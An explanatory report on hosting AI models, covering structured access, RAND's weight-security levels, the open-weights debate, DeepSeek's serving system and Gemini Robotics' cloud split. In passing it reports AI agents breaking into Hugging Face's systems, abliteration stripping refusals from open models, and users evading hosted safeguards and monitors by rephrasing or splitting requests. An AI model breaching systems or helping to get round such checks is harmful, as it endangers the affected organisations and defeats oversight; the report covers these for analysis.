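# Serving AI models from hardware the provider controls

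## What serving a model from the provider's hardware means

A company that has trained an AI model can let people use it without giving anyone a copy. The company runs the model on machines it controls, and users send questions and receive answers over the internet. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a few companies, including OpenAI, publish some models and keep others on machines they control.

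A hosted model is one that people can query while its weights stay on machines the provider controls. They query it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers. The weights are numbers stored in a very large file, and they are most of what the provider keeps back. Current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the finished model on an input to produce an output. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

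Anyone with a model's weights needs little else to run it without the provider. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, named two other requirements. The first is computing power for inference, which RAND estimated at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. That price assumes access to suitable machines, which a lone hobbyist may lack for the largest models. The second is the architecture, the plan by which the layers fit together. It is a small piece of information that many employees know, and an attacker might work it out from the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the code that runs the model. All of this costs little compared with training, for which RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for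 Google's Gemini Ultra.

Withholding one of the smaller pieces doesn't help much. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last bit of code needed to generate text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Toby Shevlane notes in *Structured Access* (2022) that users could find substitutes for the missing code online, which gave them the complete system.

### Four arrangements

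Between hosting a model and publishing it there are two intermediate arrangements, in which a closed model runs on somebody else's hardware.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who owns the machine | Who can see the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider, or a cloud company it rents from | The provider |
| Closed model on a customer's machine | The provider, plus a copy on the customer's machine that the customer is not supposed to extract | The customer | The customer; the provider only if the installation reports back |
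| Closed model on a user's device | The provider, plus a copy on every device, usually in a form that is hard to read | The user | The user |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists seven levels of access to models and classifies four of them as closed. At one of those four levels, customers can fine-tune a model through the API, training it further on their own examples, but never receive the weights. Open weights don't guarantee privacy, because a person who uses an open-weight model through somebody else's website sends every query to the site's operator, just as with a closed model.

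A closed model on a customer's machine is in a building the provider doesn't control, so its secrecy depends on hardware that is supposed to stop even the machine's owner from reading the memory. Models on users' devices are even harder to protect. Developers sometimes have to run models there anyway, and Shevlane gives the example of self-driving cars, which can't count on a good connection. He describes several defences from the research literature. A developer can train a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and ship that instead, add weights that wreck the model's performance if anyone changes them, or train the model to work well only with a secret key. But he calls the effort "an uphill struggle" and grants that a motivated attacker might still recover an ordinary compiled model.

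### Structured access

Shevlane's chapter is the standard argument for hosting as a safety measure. When he wrote it, AI researchers were mostly debating which information about a model to publish and which to withhold. He thought this was the wrong question for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information permits only the good ones. A user who knows enough to run the model can do anything with it, and with any less information can't use it at all.

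Shevlane argues that model weights are both information and a tool, and that hosting lets people use the tool without getting the information needed to copy or alter it. He calls this structured access and compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen each order before sending the customer the DNA. Structured access requires controls on modification and copying as well as on use, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the controls on use.

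Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses outright, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Because every query passed through OpenAI's machines, the company could refuse requests, cap the number of queries per user, monitor what people did and cut off those who broke the rules. It could also change the rules later, or retract an ability that turned out to be harmful. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the chapter, Shevlane connects this last power to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them.

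A developer that publishes a model's weights gives all of this up. It can release a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot make anyone install it. Download sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain. The safeguards inside the model are also fairly easy to remove. The CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a process that makes a model stop refusing requests, and reports finding more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The same article gives an example involving a hosted model. Anthropic discovered that people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If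 those people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would probably never have known.

One objection to structured access is that it gives a lot of power to a few companies, which also have a commercial interest in selling access. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies can set the rules that providers apply, and that open release spreads power less than people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how anyone else uses it. The second answer seems right, but it doesn't help a customer whose business depends on a provider that may raise prices, change the model or cut the customer off. The first depends on rules that mostly did not exist in 2022, when OpenAI decided for itself which uses of GPT-3 to allow.

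### What can still go wrong

Keeping the weights on the provider's machines leaves four ways for things to go wrong, and hosting helps with them very unevenly.

Hosting a model is safer than publishing its weights because an attacker has to steal them instead of just downloading them, and the provider can concentrate its defences on a small number of machines. But theft is still possible, and those machines have to answer queries from outside users, so the provider can't disconnect them from the internet. Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes a cap on outbound data a plausible defence. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

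Someone without access to a model's weights can still copy its abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Hosting the model gives only partial protection against this, because customers still receive the answers. The provider can also limit the number of queries per account and watch for suspicious patterns of use.

Hosting has its clearest advantage over open weights when authorised users try to misuse the model, because the provider sees their queries and can act on them. However, Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and a monitor can miss a harmful project whose individual steps look harmless.

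Hosting a model increases the risk that users' data will leak. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patient records in the building. If it uses a hosted model instead, it has to send those records out and trust that both the provider and the connection are secure.

### RAND's five security levels

For the first of these dangers, RAND's report supplies the scale that most later discussion uses. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level can probably stop:

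- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted attacks on anything within reach.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year.
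- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

To build the scale, RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and taking over the building by military force. It asked experts how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, then assigned the matching defence to the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could realistically carry it out. The levels are cumulative. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

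The scale rests on the judgement of 32 interviewees, and nobody has measured how often systems at each level fail. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore deserves more questions than a claim to have reached SL2, which has a fairly definite meaning. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

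The levels also cover only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. RAND deliberately left out misuse through the legitimate API and did not address the privacy of users' queries. A provider could therefore reach SL4 while customers still misuse its model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, July 2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how behind models, which are harder to protect than weights because a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

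### The case for open weights

Many serious people think hosting is the wrong default. In July 2026, technology companies set out their reasons in an open letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter was prompted by the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Writing in *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatory companies on the first day. CBS News later reported more than 70, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed, although both keep their strongest models closed.

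One argument for open weights is that an organisation can adapt a model to its own work and run a small, cheap one where that is enough. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and add that poorer regions might otherwise be shut out, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that holds the weights also keeps its data and can't lose access. Shevlane counts a provider's power to withdraw a model as a safety feature, but for the customer it is a business risk. The signatories also argue that outsiders can examine an open model and find flaws that a closed provider might miss or hide. Bengio and colleagues agree that wider study makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

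The last argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. An incident from the same month supports it. AI agents, which CBS News identifies as OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in shared models, but it says explicitly that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could also vet defenders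 in advance and relax the safeguards for them, though the defenders would still have to send the credentials outside their company.

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. In a reply on Anthropic's website, he denied wanting a ban and accepted the points about access, competition and customer control. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence against it would take years at best. Anthropic sells hosted models, so he has an interest too, but open weights could help defenders of computer networks and still be dangerous in biology.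 Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question for each model before release.

How well hosting prevents misuse also depends on which models other developers release openly. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap persists, keeping a dangerous ability behind an API delays its spread by some months, unless the developers of open models also withhold it.

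## DeepSeek's published serving system: how a request becomes an answer

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that publishes its models' weights and also hosts the models, through a free chat page and a paid API. On 1 March 2025 it published the *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, which describes the machines behind that service and gives one day's traffic and costs. Large providers rarely publish this much about how they run their models. V3 is a general-purpose language model. R1 has the same architecture, but DeepSeek trained it to reason at length before answering. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, explains much of the reasoning behind the design.

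Anyone can download R1 under the permissive MIT licence, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes in its *DeepSeek R1 0528 inference benchmarks*, so the case shows how hosting works but not how to guard weights. A provider with secret weights still has to do the same computation. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's newer serving system is largely carried over from V3's.

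### Before the model starts

Suppose a customer's software sends a 10,000-token contract and asks for a summary. The request travels over an encrypted connection and includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. A web server checks the key and the account's limits, much as any paid online service would.

Next, a load balancer, a program that distributes work across machines, chooses where to send the request. One request might contain ten tokens and another a hundred thousand, so giving every machine the same number of requests wouldn't keep them equally busy.

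The system then checks whether it has already processed the beginning of this prompt for an earlier request. If it has, it can save a lot of work by reusing the stored results. V3 has 61 layers, and nearly all information passes between tokens through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the earlier keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant, then takes information from their values. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it. They stay the same when more text follows, so the system can compute them once and store them in the KV cache.

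The cache is much bigger than the text. Zhao and colleagues report a cache of about 70 kilobytes per token for V3, which compresses the keys and values before storing them, and 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a different method. The 10,000-token contract is about 40 kilobytes of text, and V3's cache for it takes up about 700 megabytes.

If the customer asked a different question about the same contract an hour ago, the system can load the stored keys and values instead of computing them again. This only works if the new prompt starts with the same tokens as the old one, because changing a word near the start alters the keys and values of everything after it. Customers who want to reuse stored results therefore put the contract first and the question last. Reuse also makes answers faster, so response times can leak information about what other people have sent.

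DeepSeek stores these caches on disk. Its *open infra index*, a list of the infrastructure code it has released, gives a peak read speed of over 40 gibibytes per second per machine. At 70 kilobytes per token, that is around 600,000 tokens per second, nearly twenty times the rate at which one of DeepSeek's machines processed tokens from scratch in live service.

### Prefill and decode

In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens that aren't in the cache in parallel. It stores their keys and values and produces the information needed to choose the first token of the answer. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

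The speed of the chips' arithmetic limits prefill, and the speed of their memory limits decode. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many multiplications at once but have to fetch the model's weights from memory first. During prefill, a GPU can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time multiplying. During decode, it fetches the same weights to produce only one token for each answer in progress, and it also has to fetch each answer's KV cache. The multiplications take so little time that the GPU spends most of each step waiting for data.

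*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates the minimum time per step for a model like DeepSeek's V3.2, running on 16 Nvidia H20 GPUs and writing 64 answers at a time, each with about 8,000 tokens of context. Moving the weights and caches out of memory takes at least 15.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 3. The H20 has plentiful memory but is unusually slow at arithmetic, so the imbalance would be larger on most other data-centre GPUs.

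DeepSeek-V3 contains 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token, because it divides most layers into many small networks called experts and sends each token to nine of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but it reduces memory traffic much less when the system writes hundreds of answers together, because different tokens need different experts and the batch as a whole uses almost all of them. DeepSeek therefore spreads the experts over many machines, so that each GPU has to fetch only a few. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's set-up before proposing one for Huawei's chips, a decode unit has 144 GPUs, and each holds two ordinary experts and one that every token uses.

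The tokens now have to travel between machines in every layer, and this limits speed too. Zhao and colleagues work out by how much. They assume that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, that each token goes to nine experts, and that a token in transit consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. The network carries 50 gigabytes per second, so:

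(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

DeepSeek processes two batches alternately, so that one can compute while the other's data is in transit. Transferring the data takes 242 microseconds per layer, or about 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers. Even if everything else were instantaneous, a user couldn't receive more than about 67 tokens per second. A faster network would raise this limit. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would be about 1,200 tokens per second on a system of 72 tightly connected Nvidia GPUs, though they stress that nobody has tested this.

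### Why the two phases run on separate machines

Many serving systems run both phases on the same GPUs. When a long prompt arrives while a GPU is generating several hundred answers, all of them stall until the prompt's prefill finishes. *Nexus* (2025) reports that this can increase the delay between tokens more than eightfold. A user would see the text pause briefly.

DeepSeek avoids this by running each phase on its own machines. A prefill unit has four nodes (servers with eight GPUs each), and a decode unit has eighteen. After prefill, the system copies the contract's KV cache over the network to a decode unit, which writes the summary. At 50 gigabytes per second, copying the 700-megabyte cache would take about 14 milliseconds. The system can start sending the first layers' keys and values while computing the later ones, so most of the transfer adds no delay. *An Optical KV Cache Network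 for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes this technique in Mooncake, another published serving system.

The provider can send each token to the user as soon as the decode unit produces it. This is called streaming, and it's why chatbot answers appear a few words at a time. The delay before the first token arrives is called the time to first token. It includes the trip over the internet, any wait for a free machine, the cache lookup, prefill, the transfer of the KV cache and the first step of decode. For a long prompt, prefill usually accounts for most of this delay.

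Users of a reasoning model such as R1 are waiting for the first token of the answer, which comes only after the model has written out its reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial AI services, lists two companies that serve R1 at 32 to 34 tokens per second and take 60 seconds or slightly more to reach that token. At that speed, a minute is enough for about 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

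### Batching

Fetching the weights takes most of the time in decode, so providers group requests from different users into a batch and use each block of weights for every answer in the batch before fetching the next block. Each step adds one token to every answer. A bigger batch produces more text per second in total. But each step also takes longer, because the GPUs have more caches to fetch and more data to exchange, so each user's answer arrives more slowly.

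The team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, measured this trade-off between speed for each user and total output on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's V4 models. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for a single user with an H20 node to themselves. In a set-up tuned for total output, each node produces 4,670 tokens per second, about seventeen times as many, but each user gets only a small share. The single-user speed depends partly on speculative decoding, in which a small predictor drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in parallel.

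The cost of giving each user a fast response depends on the set-up. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, each GPU delivers 982 tokens per second when every user must get 50, which is enough for about twenty users. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, the older chip delivers only 74 at the same speed per user, enough for one or two. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.34 per million tokens on the H200 and $4.38 on the H100. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory (less than twice as much) that is about 1.4 times as fast, which wouldn't by itself predict a thirteenfold gap. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since the best results on the two chips came from different software and SemiAnalysis tested more than twice as many configurations on the H200.

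A provider has to choose a point on this curve, and DeepSeek chose large batches. Its users got 20 to 22 tokens per second, about a third of the network limit that Zhao and colleagues calculated. That is still around 15 English words per second, and SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debrief 128 days later* puts human reading speed at 3 to 5. More speed would therefore do little for people reading an ordinary chat answer, though it would help a lot when they are waiting for R1 to finish reasoning.

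### One day of traffic

DeepSeek's figures cover the 24 hours up to midnight on 28 February 2025. They appear in The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*.

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Share of input tokens loaded from the cache | 56.3% |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Average number of eight-GPU nodes in use | 226.75 |
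| Prefill speed per node | 73,700 tokens per second, including cached tokens |
| Decode speed per node | 14,800 tokens per second |
| Average speed per user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Stated cost | $87,072 |

The figures are DeepSeek's own and nobody has audited them, but they are consistent with each other. Dividing the day's tokens by the speeds per node gives about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, and their sum almost exactly matches the reported average. So DeepSeek needed more machines to write 168 billion tokens than to read 608 billion, partly because some of the input tokens came from the cache. Without the cached tokens, prefill speed falls to about 32,000 tokens per second per node, which is still more than twice the speed of decode.

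A node that produces 14,800 tokens per second, at about 21 per user, is writing around 700 answers at once, so the batches were large. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial copy of DeepSeek's text, gives two reasons for spreading the experts over many machines: it allows larger batches, and it leaves each GPU with less to fetch from memory.

The $87,072 daily cost is exactly what 226.75 nodes would cost at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, so it leaves out salaries, training and everything else. DeepSeek also calculated a theoretical daily revenue of $562,027, which would mean a profit of 545% of the cost, but this assumes every token was sold at R1's full price. According to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025), actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the chat page and app were free, and DeepSeek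 gave discounts at night. The company also moved some of its machines from serving to research and training at night, so it needed more nodes at busy times than the average.

Other operators have reached comparable speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the SGLang team copied the design on twelve nodes with H100 GPUs and reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node. Those were test runs with 2,000-token prompts, whereas DeepSeek served whatever its customers sent. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), engineers running R1 for the Chinese company Ant Group on the weaker H20 reported 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens per second per node. I see no reason in these results to doubt DeepSeek's claims about speed.

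### How much distance adds

If a data centre is 6,000 kilometres away, roughly the distance across the North Atlantic, every request has to travel that far and the answer has to travel back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round trip takes at least:

2 × 6,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.06 s, or 60 milliseconds

Cables don't follow the shortest path and network equipment adds some delay, so the true figure is higher. A 500-token answer at 20 tokens per second takes 25 seconds to write, and 60 milliseconds adds about 0.24% to that. This delay occurs once per request, not once per token, because the data centre sends each token without waiting for the previous one to arrive.

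The 60-millisecond delay from distance adds up for an AI agent, which works through a task by calling the model, running a command on the user's computer, sending back the result and calling the model again. Over 200 calls in sequence, the delay totals 12 seconds. If each call produces 500 tokens at DeepSeek's speed, the whole job takes well over an hour and the 12 seconds are negligible. But if each call produces only 50 tokens, at the 271 tokens per second that LMSYS measured for a single user, the model needs 0.18 seconds per call and the delay adds another third. Distance therefore matters more for this kind of work as models get faster. The provider can avoid most of the delay by running the agent's tools in the same data centre as the model. It can't do that for a robot or a live conversation, where the machine or person is at the far end of the connection.

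### Why text needs so little bandwidth

At four characters per token and one byte per character, 20 tokens per second is about 80 bytes per second. The formatting and addressing data sent with each piece of a streamed answer can multiply that several times, but even a very slow connection can carry it. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek's output for the day was about 670 gigabytes, about the size of the model's weights.

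Much more data moves between machines inside the data centre. V3's KV cache is more than 17,000 times as large as the text it comes from. For Llama 3.1 70B, *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* gives a cache size of about 21 gigabytes for a context of 64,000 tokens, which is a quarter of a megabyte of text. A provider can therefore serve users on another continent but has to keep its prefill and decode machines close together, on a very fast network.

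The weights make it impractical to move the model to the user. V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, the format DeepSeek uses for most of its calculations. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory. Even one of DeepSeek's own nodes, with eight GPUs of 80 gigabytes each, has slightly too little GPU memory to hold the whole model. The default set-up in *DeepSeek R1*, a guide from vLLM, another open-source serving project, is a server with eight H200s. V4-Pro is larger still, with 1.6 trillion weights.

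Such a model can be run privately, but not on ordinary devices. Zhao and colleagues point to software that can run all of V3 on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens per second. That matches the speed of DeepSeek's hosted service, but the server handles only one user, while a DeepSeek node serves about 700. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, a node costs $16 per hour, so decoding costs a little over two cents per hour for each answer in progress. A person who asks a few questions a day would never recover the price of the server, though a company with confidential documents might consider it cheap.

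### Long prompts and agents in 2026

DeepSeek's customers in early 2025 sent fewer than four tokens for every one they received. Coding agents sent about 320 for every one they received in AgentX, a benchmark SemiAnalysis built from records of real coding agents (vLLM, 2026). The median session had 43 turns, with a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median output of 444. The input is so long because it includes everything the agent has read and done so far. For the same reason, more than 96% of the input tokens were already in the cache, compared with 56.3% for DeepSeek in 2025.

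Without the cache, this kind of work would be extremely slow and expensive, because every small step would begin with prefill of a book-length prompt. In an extreme case, LMSYS's tuned system took 43.7 seconds to process a million-token prompt with V4-Pro. The 60 milliseconds needed to cross an ocean are negligible by comparison.

Using the cache shifts much of the difficulty to storing and moving it. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* reports that DeepSeek sends the complete KV cache to the least busy decode machines on every turn. For a model with V3's cache, 142,000 tokens would take up about 10 gigabytes. Moving that over a single link of 50 gigabytes per second takes 0.2 seconds, more than three times as long as sending the text across the Atlantic and back.

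DeepSeek responded by shrinking the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose cache needs only 890 bytes per token, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent text, partly because several layers share the same keys and values. The same 142,000 tokens would take up about 126 megabytes. The model also uses half as many weights per token in prefill as in decode, which suits customers who send far more than they receive. DeepSeek now splits serving three ways, with separate machines for converting images into a form the model can process. It keeps most of the cached data, including numbers computed from customers' prompts, on disk for at least 72 hours.

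Separating prefill from decode has spread well beyond DeepSeek. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls it the industry standard and names Google's Gemini as another service that uses it. But it isn't always an improvement. *Nexus* argues that each group of machines needs its own copy of the model, that prefill machines leave memory unused and that decode machines often leave processors idle. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested reasoning models on the smallest possible version, with one prefill worker and one decode worker, and found that performance got worse.

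That last result probably has more to do with the size of the test than with the idea. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) explains that the two groups have to be in the right proportion. If there is too much prefill capacity, finished caches pile up in front of the decode machines, and if there is too little, the decode machines sit idle. An operator with two machines can only assign one to each group, while a provider with more than 200 nodes can adjust the numbers until they match, as DeepSeek's split of about 95 to 131 suggests it did.

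Newer designs separate prefill and decode less strictly. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* proposes that decode machines handle prefill for the second and later turns of a conversation, since they already hold its cache and the new text is usually short. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) has decode machines do some of the prefill work whenever they have spare processing power, in pieces small enough not to delay the answers they are generating.

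## Gemini Robotics: when the network round trip is too slow

The 60-millisecond trip across the Atlantic and back hardly matters to someone reading a chatbot's answer, but it matters more to a robot reaching for a rolling cup, because the cup keeps moving while the robot waits for instructions. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had to deal with this delay when it adapted its Gemini models to control robot arms. Its technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a compromise in which most of the model stays in a data centre and a small part runs on the robot.

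Gemini Robotics is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the dress", and produces movements. Google DeepMind built it from Gemini Robotics-ER, a larger model that reasons about physical scenes ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). That larger model took seconds to respond and needed hardware that a robot can't easily carry.

### Splitting the model between data centre and robot

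The part in the data centre, called the backbone, is a distilled version of Gemini Robotics-ER that interprets the images and the instruction. Google DeepMind cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. A smaller part, the action decoder, runs on the robot's own computer and turns the backbone's output into motor commands. The whole cycle, from camera image to commands, takes about 250 milliseconds.

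Distance matters much more for controlling a robot than for generating text. Moving the robot from beside the data centre to the other side of the Atlantic would lengthen each cycle by at least 24%, compared with 0.24% for DeepSeek's 500-token answer.

The split also helps protect the weights. Someone who takes the robot apart might extract the decoder, but the backbone, which contains most of what the model learned from Gemini, stays in the data centre.

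Google DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics with two models that ran entirely on a workstation beside the robot. One was DeepMind's own version of π0, an open-weight VLA model. Across 20 tasks, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them, and it was the only model to succeed at all on some of the hardest, such as wrapping a wire around headphones. After further training on six longer tasks, it averaged 79% and packed a lunch box successfully in all 20 attempts, although the local models were competitive on the easier tasks.

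A strong remote model can therefore beat weaker local ones despite the delay, at least at folding clothes or packing food. Objects in such tasks mostly stay where they are, so the results are little evidence of how well a remote model would catch a ball.

### Sending several actions at once

A robot that received one command per 250-millisecond cycle would get four commands a second and move in jerks. *RoboECC* (2026), a paper on splitting VLA models between robots and the cloud, states that real-time control requires more than 30 commands a second and that unoptimised VLA models produce 3 to 5.

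Gemini Robotics reaches 50 commands per second by predicting a series of future actions in each cycle, known as an action chunk. At that rate each action lasts 20 milliseconds, so the robot needs enough of them to cover the wait for the next chunk:

250 ms ÷ 20 ms = 12.5 actions

A chunk of 13 or more actions is enough if the robot requests the next chunk while still carrying out the current one. If it finished each chunk before sending a new image, it would stop for a quarter of a second every time. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), which models the speed of π0 on different hardware, uses chunks of 50 actions, or one second of movement at 50 actions per second.

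Chunks make the movement smooth but don't make the robot react faster. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that whatever the cloud returns is based on an earlier camera image, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. If the robot carries out all 50 actions in a chunk, the last one begins about 1.23 seconds after the image was captured, and the person has moved about 1.7 metres by then.

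The robot can instead discard the rest of the old chunk whenever a new one arrives. With a new chunk every 250 milliseconds, it would act on images between 250 and 500 milliseconds old. That is better, but two successive chunks may contain different movements, such as the first passing an obstacle on the left and the second passing it on the right, and the software has to blend them without a jolt.

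If the connection drops, the robot can finish the actions it already has, which last at most a second for a chunk of 50. It then has to stop or switch to a program that runs locally. Stopping is usually fine for an arm folding a shirt, but a humanoid halfway through a step would fall over. Varying delays are also a problem because they make the number of spare actions the robot needs unpredictable. Several research systems therefore use a large model for the slow interpretation of the scene and a small local one to correct the movement from fresh sensor readings.

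Some safety functions can't wait for a response from the data centre. In *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud* (Whitwam, 2025), Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, describes the safety layers in an interview. One model reasons about what is safe, the VLA model proposes movements, and a low-level controller limits things such as the arm's force and speed. The low-level controller has to be on the robot, because otherwise a lost connection would remove the limits.

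### Running the whole model on the robot

In June 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs entirely on the robot. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) recommends it where delay matters or the connection is unreliable. Whitwam adds privacy as a reason.

It isn't clear how much faster the local version reacts. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* gives 250 milliseconds for the local version's full cycle, but the split system has the same figure, so the article may have reused it. Even if the local version is no faster on average, the robot avoids variable network delays and interruptions.

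Google DeepMind found that the loss in ability was a few percentage points on some of its own tests and larger on others. The figures below are approximate success rates from Parada's post.

| Test | Gemini Robotics | On-Device | Previous best on-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements | 60–75% | 52–74% | 11–36% |
| New tasks, after fewer than 100 examples | 80% | 68% | 53% |

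The gap grows when a task requires planning. Whitwam expects the local model to handle tying a shoe or folding a shirt, but suggests that making a sandwich would probably need a more powerful model to work out the steps.

The local model improved considerably in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares the two generations on robots that were not in either model's main training. With the most practice data tested, the success rate rose from 6.7% with the older model to 53.3% with the newer one on one robot, and from 33.3% to 75.6% on another. Google DeepMind still lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2, a larger model from the same month, controls a whole humanoid, including a hand with 22 independent movements.

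The strongest version still depends on the data centre. Parada (2026) announced a new model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November 2026. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, summarising a report by Ars Technica, says that the model runs on cloud servers, so commands can be delayed. According to Google, humanoids using the system still assembled car parts in several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Factory work is repetitive enough to suit a system that reacts slowly.

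Planning tolerates more delay than movement does. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model from July 2026, breaks a task lasting several minutes into steps and passes each step to a VLA model. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* explains that the reasoning model can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. This hides the delay as action chunks do, but over seconds instead of milliseconds.

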